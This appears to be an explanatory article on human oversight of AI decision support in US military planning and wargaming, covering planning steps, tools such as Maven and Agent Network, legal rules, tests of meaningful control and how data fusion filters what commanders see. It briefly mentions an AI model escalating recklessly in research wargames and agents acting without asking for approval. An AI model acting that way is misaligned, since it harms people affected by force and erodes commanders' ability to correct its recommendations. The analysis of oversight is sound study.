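# Human oversight of AI decision support in military planning and wargaming

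## Military planning, wargaming and the tools that assist them

Military commanders plan with a staff, a group of officers who gather information, work out what the force could do, and write the orders the commander issues. Since 2017, when the Pentagon founded Project Maven to search drone video for objects of interest, the US military has brought AI software into more and more of this work. Most of that software is decision support, which means it supplies information, forecasts or recommendations to a person who keeps the formal power to decide. Human oversight means that this person and the staff around them can check what the software supplies and refuse it. The points at which they can do so depend on how military planning works.

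### From mission to order

The US Army plans with the military decision-making process (MDMP), which Kuczynski's *Military Decision-Making Process* (2023) describes as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply critical thinking and doctrine to a problem. Its seven steps are receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, comparison, approval, and orders production. The list has hardly changed since it appeared in an old U.S. Army field manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*. Harrell's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) still treats the MDMP as the main planning process of a division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more. Other forces plan in much the same way. The handbook of CIMIC-COE, a NATO-accredited centre for civil-military cooperation, also has seven steps for land tactics, grouped into three phases.

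Suppose a division has to cross a river and hold the far bank. Planning begins when the order arrives from the headquarters above, or when the commander expects it. The staff collects maps, intelligence reports and the order itself, and each section updates the running estimate it keeps for its own field, such as fuel or the enemy. The commander decides how much time to spend, which steps to shorten and what guidance to give first. The division then sends a warning order to its subordinate units so they can start preparing.

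Mission analysis is the largest step. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) divides it into eighteen tasks. The staff identifies what the higher order requires, both explicitly and by implication, and studies the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians. It separates facts from assumptions and drafts a problem statement and a mission statement. Meanwhile, the commander analyzes the mission separately, to have a comparison for the staff's work. At the end, the commander settles the mission statement and issues planning guidance and an intent (the purpose, key tasks and end state). The criteria for comparing plans are also set in this step, before any plan is drafted.

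Next the staff develops courses of action, which are candidate plans that state who does what, where, when and with which forces. For example, one might force the bridge at dawn, while another might feint there and cross upstream by night. The staff produces a sketch and a written statement for each, and the commander decides which to test. An option left out at this stage is unlikely to be chosen later. Harrell notes that a few planners often do this work in one daily meeting, without enough time or scrutiny from the rest of the staff.

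In course of action analysis, the staff wargames each plan move by move, working through friendly action, enemy reaction and friendly counteraction. This produces corrections to the plan, a list of points at which the commander will have to make a decision, and a synchronization matrix, which is a table of what each unit needs on each day. The commander doesn't have to make any final decisions at this stage, but their guidance may determine which events the staff tests.

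To compare the surviving plans, the staff scores them against the criteria and recommends one. Staffs often use a weighted sum, in which a plan's total is Σ wᵢrᵢ, with wᵢ the weight of criterion i and rᵢ the plan's score on it. Suppose the bridge plan scores 3 for speed and 1 for protecting the force, and the night crossing scores 1 and 2. With equal weights, the bridge wins by 4 to 3. If protection counts triple, the night crossing wins by 7 to 6, even though the scores on each criterion are the same. In 2016 the U.S. Army amended its *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) to correct errors in how to weight the criteria.

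At the approval briefing, the commander picks a course of action, alters one, or rejects them all and sends the staff back to work. The commander also accepts the remaining risk at this briefing. The staff then writes the operation order with its annexes, and the commander reviews and signs it. In a long fight the cycle repeats, with one cell controlling the current battle while others plan the next two.

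Real staffs fall well short of this description. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reported in 2015 that units had lost much of their ability to plan in detail and often skipped steps when time was short. In 2026, Harrell relayed Army trainers' observation that plans in division exercises go from development straight to targeting without a wargame. The long-range planning cell has nine authorised posts. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls a battalion's rehearsal for a night attack in which four companies would follow one route to the objective. When a company commander asked about the order of march, the senior officers realised they had not set one. The fair comparison for a planning tool is therefore a tired and undermanned staff. Measured comparisons of this kind appear later, with the tools that write courses of action.

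### Two kinds of wargame

In the planning process, the staff uses a wargame to test its own draft plan. Typically the operations officer plays the friendly force, the intelligence officer plays the enemy, and everyone notes where the plan fails. The aim is to improve the plan, not to produce a winner.

A stand-alone wargame, unlike one run as part of operational planning, can be held when no operation is in preparation. Players act as commanders or governments, their decisions change the situation, and an umpire rules on the results (adjudication). Armed forces and research institutes run these games to train officers, study how people choose in a crisis, or test policies. Applying evidence from one kind of wargame to the other requires an argument that it carries over. An AI model that escalates recklessly as a head of state in a research game may still plan a river crossing competently,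 so skill at such planning is not evidence of restraint in a crisis.

In both kinds, someone has to decide what happens when forces meet, and people were calculating the answer long before today's AI. The best-known calculations use Lanchester's equations, in which each side's rate of loss is proportional to the number of opponents shooting at it. If two equally good forces have sizes A and B, then A² − B² stays constant as both shrink. A force of 2,000 that fights a force of 1,000 until the smaller one is destroyed therefore has √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,730, soldiers left.

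*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) gives several reasons to distrust exact numbers in military planning. Morale, leadership and surprise are hard to measure. South African operations researchers doubted that Lanchester's theories apply to real battles at all, and a 1988 publication of the US Congress concluded, about a rival model, that no equation captures everything that decides a fight. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, does not reject numbers, and he cites work on 752 historical battles that found force ratios and casualty estimates useful. As a warning, he cites the body count in Vietnam, which units inflated to please their superiors. In a later study, only 2 percent of American commanders called it an effective measure.

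### Language models, agents and weapons

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to continue text. Given a military order and a question about it, an LLM produces words that plausibly follow. It has no map or fuel ledger unless somebody connects one, and its answers can be fluent but wrong. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, contrasts LLMs with computer-vision models, which often learn from specialised data to do one job, such as drawing a box round a vehicle in drone video. An agent is an LLM joined to tools and memory so that it can carry out several steps without new instructions. For example, it could look up the fuel stocks, compare them with the planned distance and draft the resupply annex.

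A decision-support system only makes recommendations, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and engages targets itself. The two can look alike to the operator. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user of Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, picks a target that a model has detected, compares the available strike assets, and orders the strike, all in one interface. This is still decision support because a person makes those choices.

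Officials and engineers describe a person's role in relation to a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before each consequential action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and no one can intervene. Decision support puts a human in the loop by definition, but the term leaves open how much time the person has, what they know and whether they can realistically refuse. The tests for nominal control depend on those factors. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that junior leaders under time pressure will tend to follow recommendations without examining them, which blurs the boundary between support and automation.

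### The 2026 strategy and the tools in use

In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the US administration's current name for the Department of Defense, ordered its forces to become "AI-first". Two of the memo's seven priority projects are directly relevant to planning. Agent Network is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Ender's Foundry is to speed up AI-enabled simulation. The memo also directs the services and commands to work AI into military planning, tactics and experimentation. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

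The memo emphasizes speed throughout. Suppliers' newest models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release, so a staff could train with one model and plan with its successor. A new board may waive non-statutory requirements. The memo accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what its users intend. It orders metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but none for how often a commander or staff catches a bad recommendation. That omission seems strange if the human decision is the safeguard.

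The memo also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude model had powered Maven's language functions, refused that wording because it wanted to keep its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A contract dispute that involves no planners can therefore change the tools they use for drafting.

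Maven is the most widespread of these tools. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every combatant command, the level that runs a regional theatre, already used it. In May, the department's chief digital and AI officer told a House subcommittee that Maven had over 50,000 users (Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). This official count is safer than CSIS's estimate of roughly 80,000, which extends a growth rate claimed by the supplier, Palantir. Neither figure separates people who plan operations from people who review imagery. In August, sources cautioned in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) that the department had disclosed very little about progress beyond fragmented deployments.

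The newest tool is Agent Network. On 26 June, Edwards (2026) reported its launch in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Department of War promises commanders options "within seconds" in its own announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, and states that the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously.

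The table places the main documented tools on the planning steps. The middle column is an inference from each tool's described functions.

| Tool | Planning steps it touches | What it is documented to do as of 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Mission analysis, course of action development; also targeting during execution | Fuses intelligence feeds on one map, labels objects, ranks assets for a strike; LLM tools answer questions and work on uploaded documents | CSIS |
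| Agent Network | Mission analysis, course of action development | Agents scan intelligence and operational systems and turn findings into options | Department of War |
| Ender's Foundry | Course of action analysis; stand-alone simulation | Simulates human-machine teams and new tactics, using data from live exercises | Stanley |
| Joint Sustainment Decision Tool | Course of action development and analysis, for supply | Supports decisions on sustainment and risk in the Indo-Pacific; work continues | Stanley |
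| GenAI.mil | Any step that involves reading or drafting | Gives over 1.2 million users access to commercial models; its agents look up statutes and offer guidance on the law of armed conflict | Stanley |

These descriptions come from officials and suppliers, and none is a test result. CSIS relies in part on unpublished Palantir documents. The best public illustration it found of an LLM proposing courses of action is a 2023 Palantir demonstration, which used an invented scenario and showed planned features. A former Maven technology chief has since said that LLMs help analysts develop courses of action, so the function probably exists in some form, but this doesn't establish how well it works.

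Allied staffs use such systems too. CSIS counts NATO allies among Maven's users, and Stanley describes the Sky Blue Environment, in which the United States, NATO and the European Union coordinate training and security assistance for Ukraine. US European Command and Stanley's office developed the environment, which hosts the Pentagon's War Data Platform. European officers who plan that assistance therefore work partly in an American-built environment.

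In the earlier example of the division at the river, software may have labelled the enemy units on the far bank, an agent may have drafted the crossing plans, a simulation may have tested them, and an LLM may have written the order. The commander still receives the briefing, asks questions and signs the order, and keeps full formal authority. But the facts, options and tests behind that decision may all have come from software. Commanders have always depended on other people's work, and they could usually ask the officer who had done it where a number came from, but now that officer may also have got the number from the software.

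## Formal authority and nominal control

A commander who signs an order to cross a river has formal authority, the recognised right and duty to make that decision. Control is nominal when the commander has the power to refuse a plan but lacks the information, time or practical freedom to refuse it for good reasons. On paper, nominal control looks the same as real control. Governments have written much more about who must decide, mostly with weapons in mind, than about the conditions in which that person decides.

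### What the rules ask of the human

The main US rule, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood, 2026) lists some of its requirements: trained operators must be able to readily understand the system, see its status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A planning staff would want the same from its software, but the directive excludes systems that are not weapons.

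That exclusion leaves a large gap, as DiNapoli (2026) points out in *The End of the Loop*. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of three programs that the Army tested in 2020. TITAN gathered data from many sensors, Prometheus identified threats and produced their coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched those targets to weapons. Together they covered most of the steps from raw data to a shot, but none was a weapon, so the directive did not govern them. They would probably escape legal review as well. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war, requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful, but many programs that help to develop targets fall outside such reviews. The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, reviews weapons as a matter of policy and sees no legal duty to review new methods.

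Some American rules do cover AI that gives advice. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles call for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the department's AI, whether or not it is part of a weapon, but they set no test for whether someone understands enough. In 2024 the White House prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends that rule to decision support, but only for nuclear decisions by the president.

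A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to a Bloomberg report published in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That period ended around the start of September, so the directive may already have changed. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A better definition of a weapon would still leave planning software outside the directive unless the Pentagon also widened the directive's scope.

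Targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to strike, applies whatever tools the staff uses. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg's reporters saw the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their report. The doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, adds that the doctrine warns forces against relying too heavily on AI outputs without human control. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which would be true even if a commander approved every recommendation without reading it.

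International humanitarian law places its duties on people, whatever tools they use. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and to choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must call off an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. If a plan for a night crossing begins with artillery fire on a farmhouse that software has labelled a command post, both the officer who put the farmhouse into the plan and the commander who approves the plan have a duty to verify the label.

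Article 57 therefore applies to decision support and to staff work, but only for attacks. It does not cover a wrong fuel estimate or a badly placed reserve unit unless the error bears on an attack. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so it is arguable whether a headquarters that gives its planners only ten minutes can then use the shortage of time as a defence.

A United Nations group of government experts has spent years negotiating a draft on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The most recent version that Davidovic (2026) quotes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with the law. An earlier version that Wood cites also asks that the people responsible be able to adequately predict, trace and explain the effects.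 These provisions would be useful to someone reading a machine-drafted plan, but they apply only to weapons. The text is also still a draft, and the convention's review conference, due in late 2026, had not met by early October.

The widest coverage comes from the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that reported in 2025. It examined all military uses of AI and the whole life of a system, from design onwards, so its report covers decision support. Davidovic reports that the commission named the erosion of human judgment in decisions about force as a key concern. It put human moral agency at the centre of lawful use, by which it meant the capacity to judge right and wrong in context while staying responsible for the choice. But its recommendations bind no state. For a commander using a planning tool, the binding international rule is still Article 57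 or its equivalent in national manuals, and it covers only the parts of the plan that involve an attack.

### Who settles what the commander believes

Formal authority determines who makes a decision, but not whose account of the river, the enemy and the fuel the decision will be based on. Epistemic authority is the standing to settle whose account is used. The term has two senses that are easy to confuse.

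Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, defines epistemic authority as the right and obligation to form the beliefs on which a consequential decision rests. She pairs it with normative authority, the right and power to make choices that matter morally and legally. She acknowledges that her use of "epistemic authority" is not the standard one. Philosophers usually mean a source that you have good reason to believe over your own judgment because it is more reliable or better informed. In that sense, a meteorologist is an authority on tomorrow's fog, and a program with a good enough record could be one on fuel consumption.

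The difference matters because a program can be more reliable than a general but has no duties to anyone. If the program is wrong about the far bank, the general may have failed in her duty by not finding out whether she had reason to believe it. Davidovic, writing about LLM agents that fuse battlefield data, is concerned that software takes over forming beliefs while the obligation stays with people who can no longer meet it.

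Deferring to a better source is often the right way to meet that obligation. In a hypothetical set of 100 situations, 80 are ordinary and 20 are unusual, perhaps because the enemy has changed its camouflage. The commander reads the enemy correctly in 70 percent of each kind. The program is right in 95 percent of the ordinary situations and half of the unusual ones.

- Always trusting her own reading, she is right 70 times.
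- Always following the program, she is right 76 + 10 = 86 times.
- Following it except in the unusual situations, she is right 76 + 14 = 90 times.

Most of the improvement comes from deferring. In the last case she follows the program 80 times out of 100 but remains in control throughout, because she decides when its output counts. This assumes she can tell an unusual situation from an ordinary one. If she can't, she is back to 86 correct decisions out of 100, and she can't know which 14 are mistakes.

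Wood is less comfortable with deference, arguing that a person who simply defers to a machine stops acting as an agent and becomes a cog in it. He notes, however, that the philosopher Fritz defended deference to highly reliable decision support in 2024. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as "simply" deferring. A commander has made a judgment about her sources if she can say why she trusts the fuel figure and what would make her stop trusting it, but not if she accepts the figure just because it is on the screen.

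A program's good track record also doesn't justify relying on it for value judgments, such as whether to accept two hundred more casualties to cross a river a day sooner, because its accuracy on such questions can't be measured. When staffs compare plans using a weighted sum, the scores are partly matters of fact, and a commander may reasonably take some of them from software. But the weights express what she is willing to trade for what, so software that sets them takes over part of her decision.

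### From the fire button to the planning screen

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 while urging the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons. Article 36 contrasted meaningful control with perfunctory control. A 2014 briefing paper from the organisation gave the example of a person who must press a button for a weapon to fire but has no real control over it, because they press the button every time a light comes on and know nothing else.

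Other organisations then tried to specify what was missing. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked for full awareness of the situation, active thought about the attack, enough time to deliberate and a way to abort. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge their lawfulness, a tested weapon and trained operators. The Red Cross added limits on targets, place and duration. States never agreed on a definition. The United States repeatedly rejected the proposals. DiNapoli thinks this was partly because US officials sometimes took "control" to mean something like manual control. The UN negotiators later adopted "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead. Wood thinks they changed the wording because some states found the older phrase too political, and he sees no change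 in the underlying idea.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend the idea of meaningful human control to decision support. They start from three jobs that a human overseeing a weapon is supposed to do, which are to catch failures that the machine can't catch in itself, to be accountable to others, and to make the decision to use force as someone capable of moral judgment. With decision support, a person always makes the final choice, but they argue that this doesn't guarantee the first job gets done, and they consider that job the most important here. Someone who is rushed, overloaded and under pressure from superiors to keep up will not catch the failure, so their control is only nominal.

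They therefore propose a condition for advice, modelled on one the Red Cross wrote for weapons in 2021. The people deciding must be able to check whether the system's detections are correct and form a considered, informed view of its recommendations. They must also be able to judge the probable effects of acting on those recommendations and reject the parts they don't accept. At the river, the commander must be able to find out whether there are tanks in the wood on the far bank, understand why the system ranked the night crossing first, work out what the crossing would do to the village, and discard the artillery plan while keeping the rest.

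The condition doesn't specify how much checking is enough. Amoroso and colleagues argue from law, psychology and reported practice, and their examples concern missile warnings and target lists. A staff can check a claim about tanks against another photograph, but it can't check a claim that a crossing will succeed in the same way, because the crossing hasn't happened yet. When applied to plans, the first part of the condition mainly covers a plan's underlying facts and assumptions, and much more depends on the second and third parts.

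Amoroso and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why people run out of time. In nuclear early warning the shortage is inherent, since a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Faster detection by AI should give officers more time to think, but the stakes are so high that they would have to verify the alarm, which could use up the time gained. In other cases superiors create the shortage by expecting people to decide as fast as the machine produces recommendations, a deadline the military can change.

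Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that a human placed at the end of the process gives only a nominal appearance of control, and that focusing on that person draws attention away from earlier choices, such as how engineers prepared the data. She prefers to speak of human agency, the capacity to make choices and act, which she says people and machines come to share as they work together. This better describes a modern headquarters, where dozens of people and programs have shaped a plan before anyone briefs it. However, it is harder to use as a standard, because if agency lies in the relations between all of them, it is difficult to judge whether a particular commander had enough of it on a given occasion.

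### Two objections

DiNapoli supports meaningful human control but wants the Pentagon to stop talking about loops. His first objection is that no one can say where the loop is, because the answer depends on which process is meant. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but is on the loop, only watching, if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front. The problem is severe in planning software, because the commander is in the loop for approving the plan but may be outside the loop in which an agent decided which intelligence reports to read.

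The second complaint is that a person can count as in the loop just by being present. DiNapoli uses a list of nine roles that humans play in automated decisions, taken from the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price. The roles include correcting errors and being a "warm body", whose presence preserves a human job, and a person in either role counts equally as a human in the loop. The operator of the Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, has almost no time to consider an engagement before pressing a button to authorise it. Some writers say such a person is really out of the loop.

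DiNapoli's third complaint is that officials who think in terms of loops blame the operator and overlook the designer. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's first investigation blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the ship was using, another station could take over the steering unilaterally, and the crew became confused about who had control. DiNapoli also objects, more philosophically, that talk of loops positions humans relative to the machine, when war is a human activity and the machine should be positioned relative to humans.

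He proposes replacing the loop with a baseline under which control is generally meaningful if a human remains able to understand and shape the system's outcomes. People can exercise control by designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it, and less control in one of these ways requires more in the others. He doesn't think a human must be able to redo the machine's analysis, just as a conductor doesn't need to play every instrument.

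His objections to the loop are convincing, and they apply more strongly to planning than to targeting, his own subject. He explicitly makes no claim about uses such as logistics or training. The trade between forms of control is harder to apply to planning. Testers can establish that a missile-defence gun recognises rockets, because rockets are much alike. They can also establish that a planning tool usually produces workable river crossings, but they can't test it on the particular river, against the particular enemy, after three days of rain. A commander who relied on the testing alone would not know whether this crossing was one of the exceptions.

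Some campaigners say that control is meaningful only if a human controls each attack as it happens. Wood calls this a ban in disguise, since by definition no fully autonomous weapon could meet this requirement, and neither could some missile defences already in service. He argues that people can exercise control beforehand. For example, the users of an anti-tank weapon that can't tell a tank from a bulldozer can keep it away from farmland and building sites, send it out at night when farmers are indoors, and limit how far it flies. Wood argues that if they know its weaknesses and set such limits competently, the weapon extends their will even when nobody is watching it.

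Wood then reverses the usual ranking of autonomous weapons and decision support. Decision support, where a human approves everything, is his archetype of a system onto which people offload their will. Users of an autonomous weapon have to think through the whole engagement before they launch it, whereas users of decision support may begin thinking only after they have seen a recommendation, which has by then framed the question. Wood allows that good design and training can prevent this, and he presents the distinction as a first sketch. He also assumes that users act in good faith and know their equipment, which somewhat favours the weapon in the comparison, since a careless officer can launch a drone with as little thought as another gives to approving a plan.

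Still, his argument about the order of events fits military planning well. In the US Army's process, the commander's own analysis, the guidance and the criteria come before the first draft plan. A commander who does this work properly before turning to the software has set limits in advance, much as Wood's soldier does with the anti-tank weapon. If she skips those steps because three finished plans are already on the screen, she is doing what he calls offloading.

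### Five tests and one commander

Combining DiNapoli's two verbs, "understand" and "shape", with the condition from Amoroso and colleagues gives five tests of whether a commander's control is more than nominal.

1. **Information.** Can she find out what a recommendation rests on, and check the important parts against something other than the same system? Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece, makes the point about independence: if human and machine depend on identical inputs, oversight may be an illusion.
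2. **Time.** Does she have long enough to make those checks and think about the result before she must decide?
3. **Competence.** Does she, or someone on her staff, know both the military problem and the ways in which this tool tends to fail?
4. **Freedom to refuse.** Can she reject the recommendation without a penalty that acceptance doesn't carry, and does she have anything else to do instead?
5. **Effect.** Would a different judgment on her part have led to a different order? Davidovic's minimum standard is similar: human judgment must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.

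Suppose that at two in the morning, an AI agent has drafted three plans for a division to cross a river: force the bridge at dawn, cross upstream before first light, or wait a day for more bridging equipment. It ranks the upstream crossing first. The general commanding the division must issue her order by 2:40, because the corps above her shortened its deadlines once drafting a plan took minutes instead of hours.

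All three plans assume a single enemy company on the far bank. That estimate comes from drone images two days old, but the screen doesn't show the date. Comparing the plans won't reveal the problem because they all share it. A patrol has reported hearing vehicles there, but the report went into the same system, which gave it a low weight, and nobody has mentioned it to her. She therefore fails the information test on the enemy's strength. She would also fail the time test, because the intelligence section needs ninety minutes to trace the estimate to its source and she has forty. The time shortage is induced, since the corps could end it with a phone call.

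She is competent to assess some of the agent's work but not all of it. She has practised river crossings for twenty years, and she sees at once that the upstream plan leaves her engineers without cover for an hour, which the agent had not flagged. But no one in the headquarters knows that the software has no data on how fast the river runs after heavy rain, so no one asks about it.

Regulations allow the commander to reject all three plans the system recommends, but her staff has no other plan to offer because the officers who used to draft them have moved to other duties. The corps also requires a written reason when a commander overrides a recommendation, but not when she accepts one. Amoroso and colleagues describe how this encourages acceptance, since an officer who overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong takes the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the machine.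 The commander can choose among the three plans, but her authority to reject them all is mostly nominal.

She picks the bridge because of the exposed engineers. Her judgment changes the order, and her reason explains why the division took the bridge, so she passes the test of effect on the choice between plans. But she never forms a judgment of the enemy's strength that could affect the order, and if a battalion is waiting at the bridge, that will matter more than her choice. Her signature covers both, so the order won't show which part she controlled.

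In a second version of the case, she has two more hours and knows the date of the images, and an engineer on her staff knows that the software has no data on the current. Her planners are back at their desks and have drafted a fourth plan of their own. The corps wants a written reason for every decision, whether she accepts the recommendation or overrides it. The intelligence section finds the patrol's report, and she sends scouts across, who find one company after all. The engineers find cover for the upstream site and measure the current. She then approves the plan that the agent ranked first. Although she has done what the software recommended, this time she passes all five tests because she could have checked the recommendation, refused it and ordered something else.

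A high approval rate doesn't show that control is nominal. A commander who approves 95 plans out of 100 may be checking carefully if 95 of them are sound. The better measure is how much more often she approves sound plans than flawed ones. If she approves 98 percent of the sound plans and 97 percent of the flawed ones, her approval gives the division almost no information about whether a plan is sound. If she approves only 20 percent of the flawed ones, she is a working safeguard. An army could measure this in exercises by inserting known errors into some of the draft plans. The Pentagon did not ask for this kind of figure in its January 2026 memo.

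## How AI assembles the picture of the battlefield

Data fusion led the staff at the river to rely on old drone images and kept the patrol's report from the commander, though nobody on the staff decided to do either. Data fusion combines reports from many sources into a single account of who and what is where, which soldiers call the common operating picture.

Officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Reading all of it at two minutes a page would take 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts, so someone or something has to select what a commander sees. Oversight depends on who makes that selection and whether the commander could find out what it left out.

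### From the sensor to the screen

Armed forces keep most fusion software secret, but the US defence company Anduril publishes documentation for programmers who connect equipment to Lattice, its battle-management platform. The documentation shows what such a system records about an object, though not how any army has set it up.

Fusion can only use data that somebody collected. If the staff sent the drone along the road, it did not film the wood. Some sensors also discard most of what they measure. MathWorks' *What Is Track-Level Fusion?*, a technical explainer, describes a laser scanner that tracks objects itself and passes on only their position, speed and shape, with a measure of confidence. If the scanner's tracker misses a truck, no later step can recover it. Unless the map shades the areas that nobody has observed, a user cannot tell from it whether a wood is empty or unobserved.

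Normalisation puts the reports into a common form, with the same coordinates, units and categories. In Anduril's *Entity*, a 2025 description of the data format, each tracked object can have margins of error, a quality score from 0 to 15 and a count, which may be a range such as "Strength: 4-5". A patrol that reports "a small convoy" gives no number, so a person or a program has to supply one or leave the field empty. A free-text field could preserve the patrol's words, but if that field arrives empty, Lattice generates a description. Anduril's *Entities overview* lists the types of object that have their own icon, including a bicycle and a Cessna 172 but not a tank, so something labelled "tank" gets a generic land icon unless the programmer supplies a military symbol separately. A user would probably notice the generic icon, but would not notice that a count of "4-5" came from a report of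 "a small convoy".

Next the software matches reports to objects. A common test divides the distance between two reported positions by their combined uncertainty, which along a straight road gives d = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Suppose a drone and a radar each report a truck, and the two positions are 60 metres apart. If the drone's typical error is 30 metres and the radar's is 40, the combined uncertainty is 50 metres and d is 1.2. The software merges the reports into one truck if the threshold is 2, but keeps two trucks if it is 1. *Track Correlation*, a manual from the manufacturer Navtech Radar, warns that narrow settings make tracks harder to match and wide ones make the software more likely to join unrelated tracks.

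When Lattice matches a group of records, one record represents them all. The format has a field for recording who or what made the match, so a user who doubts the match could trace it if her screen displays that field. But the screen shows one truck, which gives her no reason to doubt it. A match can also make weak evidence look strong. If two independent reports each have an error of 40 metres, their average has an error of about 28 metres. If both reports came from the same drone through two headquarters, the error is still 40 metres, but software that treats them as independent will display 28.

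Filtering removes data that is no longer needed or was never rated highly enough. Lattice deletes each record at an expiry time less than 30 days ahead, unless the programmer exempts it. In the documentation's sample code, a track expires five minutes after its creation. That makes sense for an aircraft, but a truck that stops under trees, out of sensor view, would also disappear from the map even though it hadn't moved. Someone watching the map might notice the icon disappear, but an officer who comes on shift an hour later would not be able to.

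AI also filters text. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports an interview with the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. During the 2026 Iran war, one of its tools read diplomatic cables and summarised those likely to affect the command's mission. Officers who rely on the summaries have no way to notice a relevant cable that the tool missed.

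Ranking keeps every object but can have the same effect as removing some. Anduril's *Get entity* includes a target priority field that can mark an object as a threat or a high-value target. A staff with time to examine only ten of four hundred objects will not examine the rest. Users can see the order and may be able to scroll down, but they can't tell from the order alone what would have changed it.

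The last step is to summarize the information for the commander. Another Transportation Command tool summarized the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a job that the official said used to occupy four or five people for hours. Nobody has independently checked the time saved. Other tools filled gaps in the fuel data with estimates, which look like measurements unless the display marks them.

A summary can also contain a conclusion that appears in none of its sources. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a software vendor gives the hypothetical example of an AI model that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records to predict which units will have readiness problems within 60 days. He was worried about secrecy, but his example also shows why links to sources aren't enough to check a summary. An officer could open every record without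 finding the prediction, so she would have to redo the inference to check it.

Small losses add up over these six steps. If each step kept 95 percent of the important reports, and the losses were independent, about 74 percent would reach the commander.

### Fixed rules and agents

A fixed pipeline can do most of this with rules that engineers wrote, or models they trained, before the operation began. Davidovic argues that an LLM agent changes the human role much more, because of four features that also make it useful.

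| Feature | What a fixed pipeline does | What an agent can do | What the user may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Asks for a human at thresholds that engineers chose beforehand | Sends another sensor to look, or carries on without asking | The moments when it could have asked |
| Interpretation | Needs data in an agreed format | Reads patrol reports and radio transcripts; treats a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 as one vehicle | The readings it explained away |
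| Goal-directedness | Watches for events on a preset list | Splits "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into tasks and reorders them when a new track appears | How its tasks differ from what the commander meant |
| Dynamic memory | Applies its current rules to each new input | Recalls that a similar pattern came before an ambush and raises the threat level | Why two situations that look alike got different ratings |

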